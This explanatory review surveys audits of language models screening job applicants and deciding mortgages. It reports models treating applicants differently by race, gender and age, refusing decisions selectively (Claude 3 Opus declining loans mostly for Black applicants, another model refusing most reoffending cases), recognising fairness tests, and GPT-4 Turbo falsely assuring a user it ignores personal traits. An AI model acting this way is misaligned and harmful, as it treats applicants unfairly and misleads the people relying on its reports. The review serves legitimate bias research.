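Requiring the answer as a function call made no detectable difference, although the estimate for yes-or-no decisions was imprecise. Rewording the instruction had an effect of only 0.01 points once the researchers compared similar applications. The effect had at first looked much larger, with Black applicants scoring 0.32 points lower than white applicants under one rewritten instruction, because a scheduling flaw had given the Black names weaker applications in that part of the experiment.

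### How often models recognise a test

Besides the open question about what a request had been for, Vohra and Ravikiran also asked a multiple-choice version. The share of answers that called the request a fairness or bias test depended heavily on which question they used:

| Applications in the request | Multiple-choice question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Identical except for names of different races | 100% | 89% |
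| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Varied quality, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Varied quality, names of one race and gender | 74% | 5% |

The last row contains no racial or gender difference, so the 74% is a false alarm. Models apparently chose "A test of fairness or demographic bias" because it was one of the options. Answers to the open question are probably closer to what a model would notice unprompted, but they still show only what it writes when asked.

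When the models judged one application at a time, none of their answers to the open question mentioned a fairness test. Audits that use single applications, such as the one by Gao and colleagues, are therefore less likely to measure how a model behaves when it detects a test than audits that put identical candidates side by side.

### Scores and pass/fail decisions

An answer format can also make a model less sensitive to things that should matter. Roy and colleagues tested six formats on 210 résumés, made up of 15 versions for each of 14 jobs: pass or fail, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates and a ranking of four. Each of their four models judged each résumé 20 times. This table gives the share of jobs in which removing required qualifications lowered the average result:

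| Model | Pass/fail, one removed | Score, one removed | Pass/fail, three removed | Score, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 86% | 36% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 79% | 86% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 79% | 14% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 100% | 79% | 100% |

The comparison makes scoring look somewhat better than it is, because any drop in the average score counts, however small, and a score that varied at random would drop about half the time. Pass/fail decisions may not reflect a small change in the model's assessment when the candidate passes 20 times out of 20. But the pass/fail results are still poor, since with three *required* qualifications missing, Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted the candidate as often as before in 12 of the 14 jobs.

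A score therefore gives an employer more information, but it can also pass on small differences that have nothing to do with the job. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on résumés without names, in which languages, hobbies and activities hinted at ethnicity and gender in Singapore. Candidates for each job had identical qualifications. When the models scored résumés separately and the top scorers made the shortlist, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. When the models compared each résumé with a version without these details, men ranked higher among Chinese and white candidates but lower among Indian and Malay ones. So the format can change the direction of a gender gap as well as its size.

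### The order of candidates

A position effect is a change in a candidate's result caused only by the order in which candidates are listed. In the rankings that Vohra and Ravikiran studied, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places. In standardised units, this effect was 0.094, and the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The difference is within the margin of error, so position mattered at least about as much as race or gender, but not demonstrably more.

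Roy and colleagues found much stronger effects in the opposite direction. All four of their models picked the better of two résumés more often when it came second, 58% more often for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% more often for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the better résumé came first, those two models chose it less than half the time. In groups of four, the strongest candidate did best when listed last and worse the closer she was to the top of the list.

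Neither team tested why the two results differ, but the most likely reason is that they used entirely different models. Order effects have varied between models for years. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023) found in *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT* that ChatGPT favoured options near the start of a list. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports strong order effects in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The patterns differed, with GPT-4's probability of choosing a given candidate often close to 0 or 1.

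The tasks and measures also differed. Vohra and Ravikiran had models write a rank for every candidate, starting with the first on the list, and measured the average rank. Roy and colleagues measured how often a model picked the strongest candidate, which it did just after reading the last résumé. Either difference could affect which position benefits. The rule on ties is a less convincing explanation, since both teams allowed them, at least when Roy and colleagues compared pairs.

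In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models' choices moved towards the start of the list as the number of options grew, even though the right answers were spread evenly. Reversing the numbers attached to the options showed that the cause was the order of the options, not a preference for low numbers. An audit with two or four candidates may therefore not predict how a model chooses among 50.

Order effects can cause group differences. If a system lists applicants alphabetically, surnames that are common in one ethnic group may cluster near the top. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results, as Tan and colleagues did, but four candidates can be listed in 24 orders and ten in more than 3.6 million. Shuffling the list at random takes less computation and stops any group from benefiting systematically, although individual candidates still gain or lose by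 chance.

Scoring candidates one at a time avoids effects from the order of candidates, but the order of information within an application can still affect the score. *On Psychology of AI* used pairs of candidates, one with the positive traits listed first and the other with the negative traits first. Gemini gave the higher score to the negative-first candidate in 59% of pairs and to the positive-first candidate in 1.5%. ChatGPT and Claude usually gave both candidates the same score.

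### Reasoning before the answer

A strict answer format doesn't necessarily prevent a model from reasoning. Many current models can write out intermediate steps before giving the required yes or no, though the employer's software may discard those steps. Apsel and Jones found that reasoning before answering made some models' word associations much less stereotyped, but the evidence on decisions is less encouraging.

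In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) gave three open models short descriptions of people and asked whether each person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend or would default on a credit card. They paired each description with another that differed only in sex or race. The models gave different answers to the two descriptions in 1.7% of 41,404 usable pairs with reasoning off, and in 8.6% with reasoning on. Reasoning removed 620 disagreements and created 3,508.

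Some increase in disagreements was to be expected. Nearly all the twins had received the same answer to begin with, so even random changes would have created more disagreements than they removed. In many cases the new disagreements were also split about evenly between the groups. When Qwen3-32B predicted income, 186 of them favoured the man and 176 the woman. But when QwQ-32B predicted reoffending, it expected only the non-white twin to reoffend in 269 new cases and only the white twin in 82. Overall, the gap between groups grew in four of the nine combinations of model and task, shrank in four and stayed about the same in one.

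Reasoning also affected refusals. With reasoning off, one model refused to judge most of the reoffending cases, so Pan and colleagues had to drop 3,570 of its 5,000 pairs. If an employer or a court turned reasoning on, a model might stop refusing, which could matter more than any change in its error rate.

Asking for a short explanation doesn't reliably help either. Tan and colleagues had their models write two or three sentences before each verdict. The average difference between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in head-to-head comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in scoring, but some models improved and others got worse.

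Reasoning does not remove order effects either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures position bias on a scale where 0 means none. When four small models explained their reasoning before choosing, the bias grew in three of them. In Llama 3.1, for example, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63. In Qwen 3 it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the model switched to favouring the other position.

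*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models for human-like errors of judgement, with limits on reasoning length from 0 to 8,192 tokens. No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer.

Some evidence from hiring points the other way. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, the small rating advantage of Black applicants fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. Gringras found that asking five models to reason first changed their accuracy on a mixture of bias and factual questions by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, so it did little harm and sometimes helped.

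Employers can't always turn off a model's reasoning. The service through which Vohra and Ravikiran used Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't allow it, and even at the lowest setting the model wrote an average of 327 tokens of reasoning per request.

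## What audits of résumé screening have found

Gao and colleagues gave all fourteen models the same yes-or-no task, which makes the models easier to compare. The audit used 6,006 entry-level American job postings, sampled to resemble those of the large firms that Kline and colleagues studied, with four pairs of applicants for each posting. The gender test compared men and women of the same race in 48,048 pairs.

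In this table, positive gaps favour white or male names over Black or female ones. A pair is split if only one of the two applicants gets a yes. The first two columns of figures come from the race test.

| Model | Said yes | Pairs split | White − Black gap (points) | Male − female gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 5.8% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 9.5% | −0.35 | −5.80 |
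| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 3.8% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 15.2% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 4.1% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 3.7% | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 8.1% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | 11.7% | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 9.2% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | 6.9% | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 5.6% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
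| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 7.4% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 2.3% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 5.9% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one to significantly favour white names or men. Seven of the thirteen later models clearly favoured Black names, and two more did so by margins that were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women, one of them only barely.

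Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap in the other direction. Only the white-named applicant got a yes in 1,460 pairs, and only the Black-named one did in 2,183:

callback gap = 100 × (1,460 − 2,183) / 24,024 = −3.01

McNemar statistic = (723 − 1)² / (1,460 + 2,183) ≈ 143

GPT-3.5-turbo had a smaller gap than Llama but a higher statistic, 186, because Llama changed its answer far more often in both directions, and most of those changes cancelled out.

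Even GPT-5.4-mini, which has no detectable racial gap, gave different answers to the two applications in more pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo did. Some of these differences may be random, since a hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt. Sending each application twice would show how many, but Gao and colleagues do not report doing this.

Some of the individual results look unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B answered yes for 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the two tests used the same prompt and the same kind of applicant. One of the tests probably went wrong, so the model's small racial gap is weak evidence of fairness.

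The GPT-3.5-turbo result has a different problem because the model approved 91% of applicants. At that rate, a gap of 2.12 points means it rejected Black-named applicants a little over a quarter more often than white-named ones. But an employer with 10,000 applications for 100 jobs needs a screener that passes far fewer than 9,100 of them, and the gap could be quite different under a stricter standard.

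### The same model, different directions

Gaebler and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and made eight versions of each, changing names, pronouns and other clues to cover every combination of four racial groups and two genders. Eight models then scored them. The models gave women moderately higher scores than men, and mostly gave Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher scores than white ones. GPT-3.5's gaps were in the same direction and about average in size for the eight models.

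The school district was unusually diverse, so the models might have been favouring applicants who resembled the pupils. Gaebler and colleagues tested this by replacing every mention of the district with the name of a mostly white one in West Virginia, and GPT-3.5 still favoured the same groups. It also favoured them when it was given only the résumé, without the interview transcript.

The two audits used different jobs, application materials and answer formats, and possibly different versions of GPT-3.5, so we cannot tell which difference reversed the result. But anyone using one audit to predict the other's result would have gotten the direction wrong.

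Other audits also disagree. *The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also tested GPT-3.5, and *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites it as evidence of discrimination against women. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had ten models score real, anonymised résumés and found the opposite, which it calls "reverse bias and overdebiasing". VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an audit by An and colleagues of five leading models, which scored women higher than similar men but Black men lower than similar white men.

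Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, summarise their audit of a different kind of screener. It turns the job description and each résumé into embeddings, the lists of numbers described earlier, and ranks the résumés by how close they are to the job description, without having a model write a verdict.

| Audit | Models | Cue | Outcome | Who did better |
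|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Names, pronouns and other clues | Score from 1 to 5 | Women; mostly Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants |
| An and colleagues, in VoxDev | Five leading models | Race and gender | Score | Women; Black men did worse |
| Armstrong and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Race and gender | Ratings | Men |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Ten models | Gender | Score, turned into a rank | Women, in at least one industry for seven models |
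| Wilson and Caliskan | Embedding models | Names | Closeness to the job description | White and male names; Black men did worst |

A model's preference can also depend on whether it compares candidates directly. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, cites a study in which models picked the woman more often when choosing between a man and a woman with matched qualifications, but came closer to parity when judging each résumé alone.

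### Averages that hide opposite gaps

The audits may disagree partly because they covered different jobs. For *Automating inequality?*, published in the journal PNAS in November 2026, researchers at Bocconi University in Milan had six models write 35,280 résumés for men and women in 98 occupations, then studied how models scored them. The average gender gap in screening was near zero, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones.

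In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School says that women's and men's scores differed by about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman was 4.8 percentage points less likely than a man to pass the first screening. If a model disadvantaged women this much in half of all jobs and men equally in the other half, an audit that pooled the jobs would show no gap.

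This project's conclusion has changed. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, a 2024 summary by Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, reported that the models discriminated against women, most of all in male-dominated occupations. The published paper still reports the pattern across occupations but no longer reports an overall disadvantage for women.

Gao and colleagues report each model's gender gap only for all occupations combined. GPT-5.4-mini advanced only the man in 1,738 pairs and only the woman in 1,684. These similar totals could reflect even treatment in every job, or opposite preferences that cancel out, such as for men as warehouse associates and women as office assistants.

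Pooling results can hide racial gaps in the same way. Fortune (2026) reports that in a study of a hiring algorithm already in use, 25.87% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the results were discriminatory under federal guidelines. The discrimination no longer showed up when positions were merged into occupation groups.

Stereotypes about jobs don't explain every gap, however. A Mexican audit by Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) also found gender effects that varied by occupation, but the models favoured women for chief financial officer. Even a breakdown by occupation may miss some differences in treatment. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026), a study at the freelance marketplace Malt, found minimal average discrimination, but the same signs of ability counted for more in some demographic groups than in others.

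The Bocconi study also found gender differences that a name-swapping test would miss. The models wrote different careers for men and women, so a classifier could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time after the researchers removed direct references to it from the résumés. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* describes an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT wrote almost 17,300 résumés for each gender. It made the women younger and less experienced, then scored their résumés lower. A screener that treats identical résumés equally can still score women lower if they use a chat assistant to write their résumés, because the assistant may write a woman a different résumé than it would write for a man with the same background.

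### Biases that form during hiring

These audits all look for prejudices that a model already has. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models develop new ones. They used a game that psychologists had designed for people. Its four ethnic groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, are invented, so no stereotype from the training text could apply.

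*AI招聘最隐蔽的偏见* (快刀青衣, 2026) describes a hiring simulation with 40 rounds. In each round, the model fills a job, such as doctor or street cleaner, from a pool containing one candidate from each group. It is then told whether the hire succeeded. Every candidate has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told this.

In one example, the model hired an Aima as a teacher, and the hire failed. Its reasoning then suggested that the Aima might be better at manual work, and it treated one Aima's success at collecting rubbish as confirmation. It later chose a Reku for a doctor's job. On an index of how strongly the groups ended up in different jobs, the models averaged 1.39 and human players 0.84. Which group the models favoured depended on early luck, so it changed from one run to the next.

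This kind of sorting doesn't lower the employer's success rate in the game. A model that sends every Aima to collect rubbish succeeds 90% of the time, the same as one that shares out the jobs evenly, so an employer who tracked only successful hires would see no reason to intervene. Most of the remedies Wu and colleagues tried had little effect, but rewarding the model for trying candidates from different groups reliably reduced the sorting.

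Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly. According to InternetUA's *На основі власного досвіду. ШІ може самостійно формувати нові упередження* (2026), the worst of the 15 models was OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. Apsel and Jones found only weak stereotypes in o3 on the word association test, so its good result on a test of familiar stereotypes didn't carry over to this task.

The game applies only to systems that retain information about earlier hires and how they turned out. The models in the Gao and colleagues audit assessed each applicant separately and received no feedback. An employer who adds such feedback to a screener may create a bias that didn't exist before launch, so no earlier test could have found it.

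### Did training against prejudice go too far?

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training explain the reversal in their results. A language model first learns to predict text, including the human prejudice in it. Its developers then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions and give acceptable answers. On this account, early post-training left the prejudice in place, later versions overcorrected, and recent ones have come closer to neutral.

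Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Hire Me or Not?* that GPT-4o-mini favoured women, and suggested that post-training might be adding new biases that run against traditional stereotypes. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) calls this pattern "prosocial overcorrection".

The best evidence for the hypothesis is OpenAI's sequence of models, which went from favouring white names to favouring Black names to showing no detectable gap. The embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested also fit the hypothesis. They showed the traditional bias, and embedding models usually get little of the training that makes a chat assistant polite. However, ranking by similarity is also a different task, so training may not be the reason. The hypothesis would also explain why models can favour Black names but mark down African American English, if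 developers trained them to be careful about explicit signs of race but overlooked dialect.

If the overshoot later settled, the gaps should shrink with each year of releases. Averaging the gaps that Gao and colleagues report gives a rough check:

| Release year | Average tilt towards Black names (points) | Average tilt towards women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (one model) | −2.12 | −1.92 |
| 2024 | 1.03 | 2.26 |
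| 2025 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 2026 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

(These averages count Claude Haiku 4.5 as a 2025 model. The paper dates it to October 2024, which looks like a slip.)

The gender results follow the predicted pattern, but the race results don't. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest tilt towards Black names. The high racial average for 2024 comes mostly from Llama 3.1 8B, without which it would be only 0.37. The larger Llama 3.3, released four months later, had almost no racial gap, but this could reflect its size as easily as any change in training. However, Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap in any of their 36 comparisons with five current models, which fits the idea that models have settled.

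Gao and colleagues take the correlation between the racial and gender gaps as a sign of a common cause. The correlation is about 0.31 across the 13 models with both results, but it falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. The rank correlation among the remaining twelve is weakly positive, but twelve models are too few for that to mean much. Most of the evidence for a common cause therefore comes from one old model, which is also the only model in the "before" period.

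That is a serious weakness, because the Texas audit covers the same period and contradicts it. Six of its eight models came out before 2024, and the results already generally favoured women and minorities. Either the overshoot happened earlier than Gao and colleagues suggest, or the direction of the bias depends more on the task than on the year.

The models' pay recommendations are also hard to explain by a general push in favour of women, which should have raised women's pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were up to three times likelier to hire a woman than an identical man and rated women as more qualified, yet recommended lower pay for them, in some cases around 89 cents for every dollar suggested for a man. In Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues' *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), Llama 3 likewise suggested lower pay for women in 11 of 28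 occupations and higher pay in only one. Perhaps post-training changed how the models rate people but not the salary patterns they had learned, which include the existing pay gap.

### Before and after post-training

Bone and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. They tested ten open models, each in two versions, a base model trained only to predict text and the finished model after post-training. Each version read a job vacancy and two applicant profiles and chose one applicant to interview. The researchers varied the race, gender and age of one applicant and swapped the applicants' order in half the trials. Each model made 121,600 choices.

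Overall, post-training raised the chances of Black and female applicants by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. But the racial change came almost entirely from two models. Gemma 3's penalty for Black applicants fell from 7.1 points to 0.2, and Granite 4 went from a penalty of 6.5 points to an advantage of 1.0. Both look like successful corrections that stopped close to neutral. Across the other eight models, the average effect on Black applicants' chances was about zero.

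The gender result is closer to an overshoot. Nemotron Nano 3 already favoured women by 3.3 points as a base model, and post-training increased that to 9.8. Excluding that model, the average shift towards women was only 0.5 points, though still statistically significant.

Applicants over 45 lost an average of 3.6 points after post-training and did worse in eight of the ten models. This is evidence against a general overcorrection, in which post-training teaches models to favour all groups that face discrimination. Developers may have worked much harder on race and gender than on age, in which case any overcorrection would be limited to the traits they focused on.

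Two problems complicate the comparison between base and post-trained models. First, the base models chose more erratically, and applicants' qualifications explained only 9.3% of the variation in their choices, compared with 16.5% after post-training. Randomness shrinks the measured bias, so a base model may look fairer than it is. Second, recent base models may also have been trained on a lot of text written by chat assistants, and could have picked up the assistants' habits before their own post-training.

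A better test of the overcorrection hypothesis would train two copies of one base model in the same way, except that only one copy would see the examples meant to discourage prejudice. If the hypothesis is right, only that copy should favour Black or female names, and more examples should increase the effect. None of these audits ran this experiment. Overcorrection remains a plausible explanation for some models, particularly on gender, but a poor one for the field as a whole.

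### Why a chat test could miss the tilt

A chat test for hostility to minorities typically counts insults or demeaning stereotypes. Its score has a floor of zero, and a model that favours minorities reaches the floor as easily as a neutral one. Applied to the callback gap, the same kind of scoring would be:

one-sided score = the white − Black gap if it is positive, otherwise 0

A score that penalises only hostility would give GPT-3.5-turbo 2.12 and both GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B 0, even though Llama has the largest racial gap of the fourteen models. Using this score as a training target could cause an overshoot, since it puts no limit on movement in the other direction.

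Some chat tests measure bias in both directions. The word association test that Bai and colleagues used gives a negative score to a model that reverses the stereotype. But a test of associations may miss bias in decisions. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) reports that more advanced models showed less explicit bias when questioned but more implicit bias when they made decisions as simulated people.

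Bias in favour of minorities is also hard to notice in ordinary use. A hostile remark in a chat can be screenshotted and reported in the news, but an undeserved acceptance contains nothing offensive. The applicant who lost the place sees only a standard rejection.

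## What audits of loan decisions have found

Most résumé audits of models from 2024 onwards found no racial gap or a small one in favour of Black applicants. The most detailed loan audit, which used models from 2023 and 2024, found much larger gaps against Black applicants.

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, varying the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). The prompt also gave the loan amount, property value, income, state, loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value) and debt-to-income ratio. The model had to reply with only a 1 or 0 for approval and an interest rate from 3% to 10%. They ran the main experiment in April 2024 and revised the paper in August 2025.

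A basis point, the unit in the last column, is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Extra interest for Black applicants (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 47 |
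| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 37 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 96% | 87% | 35 |

All eight models recommended significantly higher interest rates for Black applicants, but only five approved them significantly less often. An audit that recorded only approvals would have missed the disparity in GPT-4 and both Llama models.

Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer for about a quarter of the Black applicants, even after up to ten attempts, and for almost none of the white ones. In a typical refusal, it objected to the inclusion of race and recommended a qualified loan officer. Such a refusal would look like good behaviour in a chat, but if a lender's software treated a missing answer as a rejection, Opus would approve about 55% of Black applicants and 84% of white ones. That gap is nearly three times the published one, which leaves out the refusals.

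### What the 52-point figure means

Bowen and colleagues' headline result is that Black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher than white applicants to get the same approval rate. They calculated this for each model by comparing the effect of race with the effect of credit score:

equivalent in credit-score points = (approval gap ÷ change in approvals per 61 points of credit score) × 61

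For GPT-4 Turbo, the approval gap was 8.5 percentage points. An extra 61 points of credit score raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so the gap was equivalent to about 120 points of credit score. The 52-point figure is an average across models, which range from around zero for GPT-4 to about 120 for GPT-4 Turbo.

The measure also depends heavily on how much credit scores affect a model's decisions. Claude 3 Sonnet had an approval gap of only 1.1 percentage points, but its credit-score equivalent was roughly 75 points because credit scores barely affected its approvals. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had a much larger gap, 32 percentage points, but a smaller equivalent, about 67 points. For interest rates, the average equivalent was about 22 points.

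### Riskier loans

GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap was 8.5 points for an applicant with an average credit score and 13.3 points for one with a score of 654. The gap was also wider for applicants with more debt or a smaller deposit.

Some of this is arithmetic, because the gap between groups has to be small when a model approves nearly everyone. In a version of the analysis that used odds, the race label cut the odds of approval by about 70%, and this cut mostly did not vary significantly with the risk of the loan. If a white applicant has a 99% chance of approval, cutting the odds by 70% leaves an otherwise identical Black applicant with about 97%. If the white applicant's chance is 80%, the Black applicant's is about 55%. An audit that uses mostly strong applications could therefore miss a bias that greatly reduces borderline applicants' chances of approval.

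The interest-rate gap also grew, from 35 to 47 basis points, which a ceiling on approvals can't explain. On an average loan of $334,000, the applicant with a score of 654 would pay about $35,700 more over 30 years.

The size of the gap also changed over time. When the researchers repeated the GPT-4 Turbo experiment in July 2024, the approval gap was 13.5 points instead of 8.5, and the interest-rate gap was 44 basis points.

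### Race labels, names and cities

A line reading "Race: Black" is a much stronger cue than anything in a typical résumé audit, and a lender would rarely include it. Bowen and colleagues therefore repeated the GPT-4 Turbo experiment with names that more than 80% of survey respondents saw as Black or white. In another version, they gave the applicant's city instead, using the cities with the largest and smallest Black population shares in each state.

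| Cue | Approval gap (percentage points) | Interest-rate gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Race label | 8.5 | 35 |
| Name | 1.3 | 10 |
| City | 0.3 (not significant) | 6 |

The city is a weak cue for race in many places. In twelve states, the Black share of the population differed by less than five percentage points between the two cities compared. The gap was much larger in Georgia, where Stonecrest is 92% Black and Alpharetta is 10% Black.

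Other labels had smaller effects. Compared with applications that gave no race, a Hispanic label lowered the approval rate by 1.2 percentage points and raised interest rates by 12 basis points. The approval rate for applicants aged 70 was 1.6 percentage points lower than for those aged 30. Results did not differ significantly between men and women.

The researchers also ran a test on 1,000 approved mortgages, using the borrowers' real credit scores. When the prompt left out race, GPT-4 Turbo suggested rates 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers, but the difference fell to a statistically insignificant 5.5 basis points after adjusting for credit score, debt and deposit. The adjusted difference was 43 basis points when the prompt included race. Leaving race out therefore removed most of the gap that those factors didn't explain, at least in applications without names or cities.

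Bowen and colleagues argue that the extra interest makes no commercial sense, because Black and white borrowers fell behind on their payments at similar rates. But the evidence is too weak to rule out a large difference in either direction. The estimated rate was 1.1 percentage points higher for Black borrowers, with a margin of error from about 7 points lower to 9 points higher, and only about 10% of all borrowers fell behind. Even if race does predict risk, lenders are not allowed to use it in these decisions.

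### The assurance in chat

In March 2024, the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo in a ChatGPT conversation whether it would discriminate when evaluating loan applications. It replied that it used objective criteria and that its responses "do not take into account any personal characteristics of individuals". In the experiment a month later, the same model approved 96% of white applicants and 87% of Black applicants with identical finances.

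This was one question to one model, so it can't show whether models that give stronger assurances are more or less biased. But GPT-4 Turbo's assurance was wrong. The model's training text probably included the fair-lending laws, and developers also train models to give fair-sounding answers. Either could produce a good reply to a question about discrimination without changing how the model responds to a race label. This fits the evidence from Kocielnik and colleagues that a model's stated intentions poorly predict its word associations.

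### Telling the model to use no bias

An instruction in the prompt worked much better than the assurance. Bowen and colleagues put the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of the two questions and ran all 6,000 applications through GPT-4 Turbo again. The approval gap disappeared at every credit score level, and the interest-rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points.

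An instruction to comply with fair-lending law was less effective. It reduced the approval gap to 2.4 points and the interest-rate gap to 25 basis points, but it also made the model stricter with white applicants. Their approval rate fell by 4.2 points and their interest rates rose by 18 basis points. Black applicants' approval rate rose by 1.9 points, but their interest rates also rose, by 7.5 basis points, so a lender who looked only at the gap would see progress and miss that Black borrowers were paying more.

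Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, warn against relying on this kind of fix. They argue that it may hide a bias without removing it, because the model still represents race internally. But they don't report testing an anti-bias instruction, so their results don't contradict Bowen and colleagues' result. The two studies differ in several other ways:

| | Bowen and colleagues | Cook and Kazinnik |
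|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight, six of them closed | Five open models |
| Applications | 1,000 real ones, with altered credit scores | 197 simulated ones, based on real data from 2019 |
| Cue | Race label, name or city | Race label or university |
| Refusals | Possible | Blocked by software |
| Remedy tested | Instruction in the prompt | Change to the model's internal representations |

The mortgage experiment in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) also blocks refusals, which gives a complete set of answers but would hide behaviour like that of Claude 3 Opus. Cook and Kazinnik chose open models so they could examine and adjust the numbers inside them. Their adjustment reduced the gaps by about a third on average.

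Whether hiding a bias is enough depends on how reliably it stays hidden. An applicant who gets the same decision and the same rate as everyone else has little reason to care what happens inside the model. But the remaining gap of 14 basis points suggests that the instruction corrected the approval decision, which is more conspicuous, better than it corrected the interest rate. The test also covered only one model and one set of prompts, and Cook and Kazinnik show how much a prompt can matter.

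### The same model with more information

Cook and Kazinnik first gave their models only a credit score and a race, then a fuller application with income, age, loan amount and the two risk ratios. They repeated both tests with a university in place of the race label, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, which has very few Black students. Positive numbers mean that the Black applicant or Howard graduate paid more.

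| Model | Race label, score only | Race label, full application | University, score only | University, full application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +59 | +5 | +42 | +4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +13 | +32 | +1 | +16 |
| Mistral 7B | +20 | +14 | +27 | +1 |
| Command R | −97 | +23 | −13 | +12 |
| Command R+ | +10 | +16 | +24 | +12 |

(All figures are average differences in basis points.)

In a short test that mentioned only race and credit score, Command R gave Black applicants interest rates almost a full percentage point lower, but it gave them higher rates when the applicant's university was the cue for race. The short test would therefore have predicted the wrong direction for Command R, and it would have badly overestimated the gap for Llama 3.1 8B. Universities are an imperfect cue, though, since Brigham Young is a Mormon university and a model might be responding to religion or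 reputation.

The extra cost also falls unevenly, which the averages don't show. With the full application and a race label, Llama 3.1 70B gave both applicants the same rate in 163 of 197 pairs. Its average gap of 32 basis points comes from the other 34 pairs, where the difference averaged nearly 190 basis points.

Mistral's results also depended on which outcome was measured and which role the prompt assigned. When the prompt gave only a race label and a low credit score, the model's confidence in approval was higher for Black applicants than for white ones, but it also assigned Black applicants higher interest rates. In the role of a white loan officer, it set Black applicants' rates 31 basis points above white applicants' rates, while in the role of a Black loan officer it set them 37 basis points below. With full applications, Black applicants' rates were higher in both roles, by 14 basis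 points with the white officer and 7 with the Black officer.

### From a table to a prompt

Lenders usually store applicant data in tables, but a language model needs that data as text. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) tested how much the conversion matters. One format kept the table's labels, as in "age: 32, sex: female". Another used short statements, such as "age is 32, sex is female". A third described the applicant in a full sentence, such as one about a 32-year-old woman who wants a loan for her education. They ran ten open models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States and compared the models' answers with the loans' actual outcomes.

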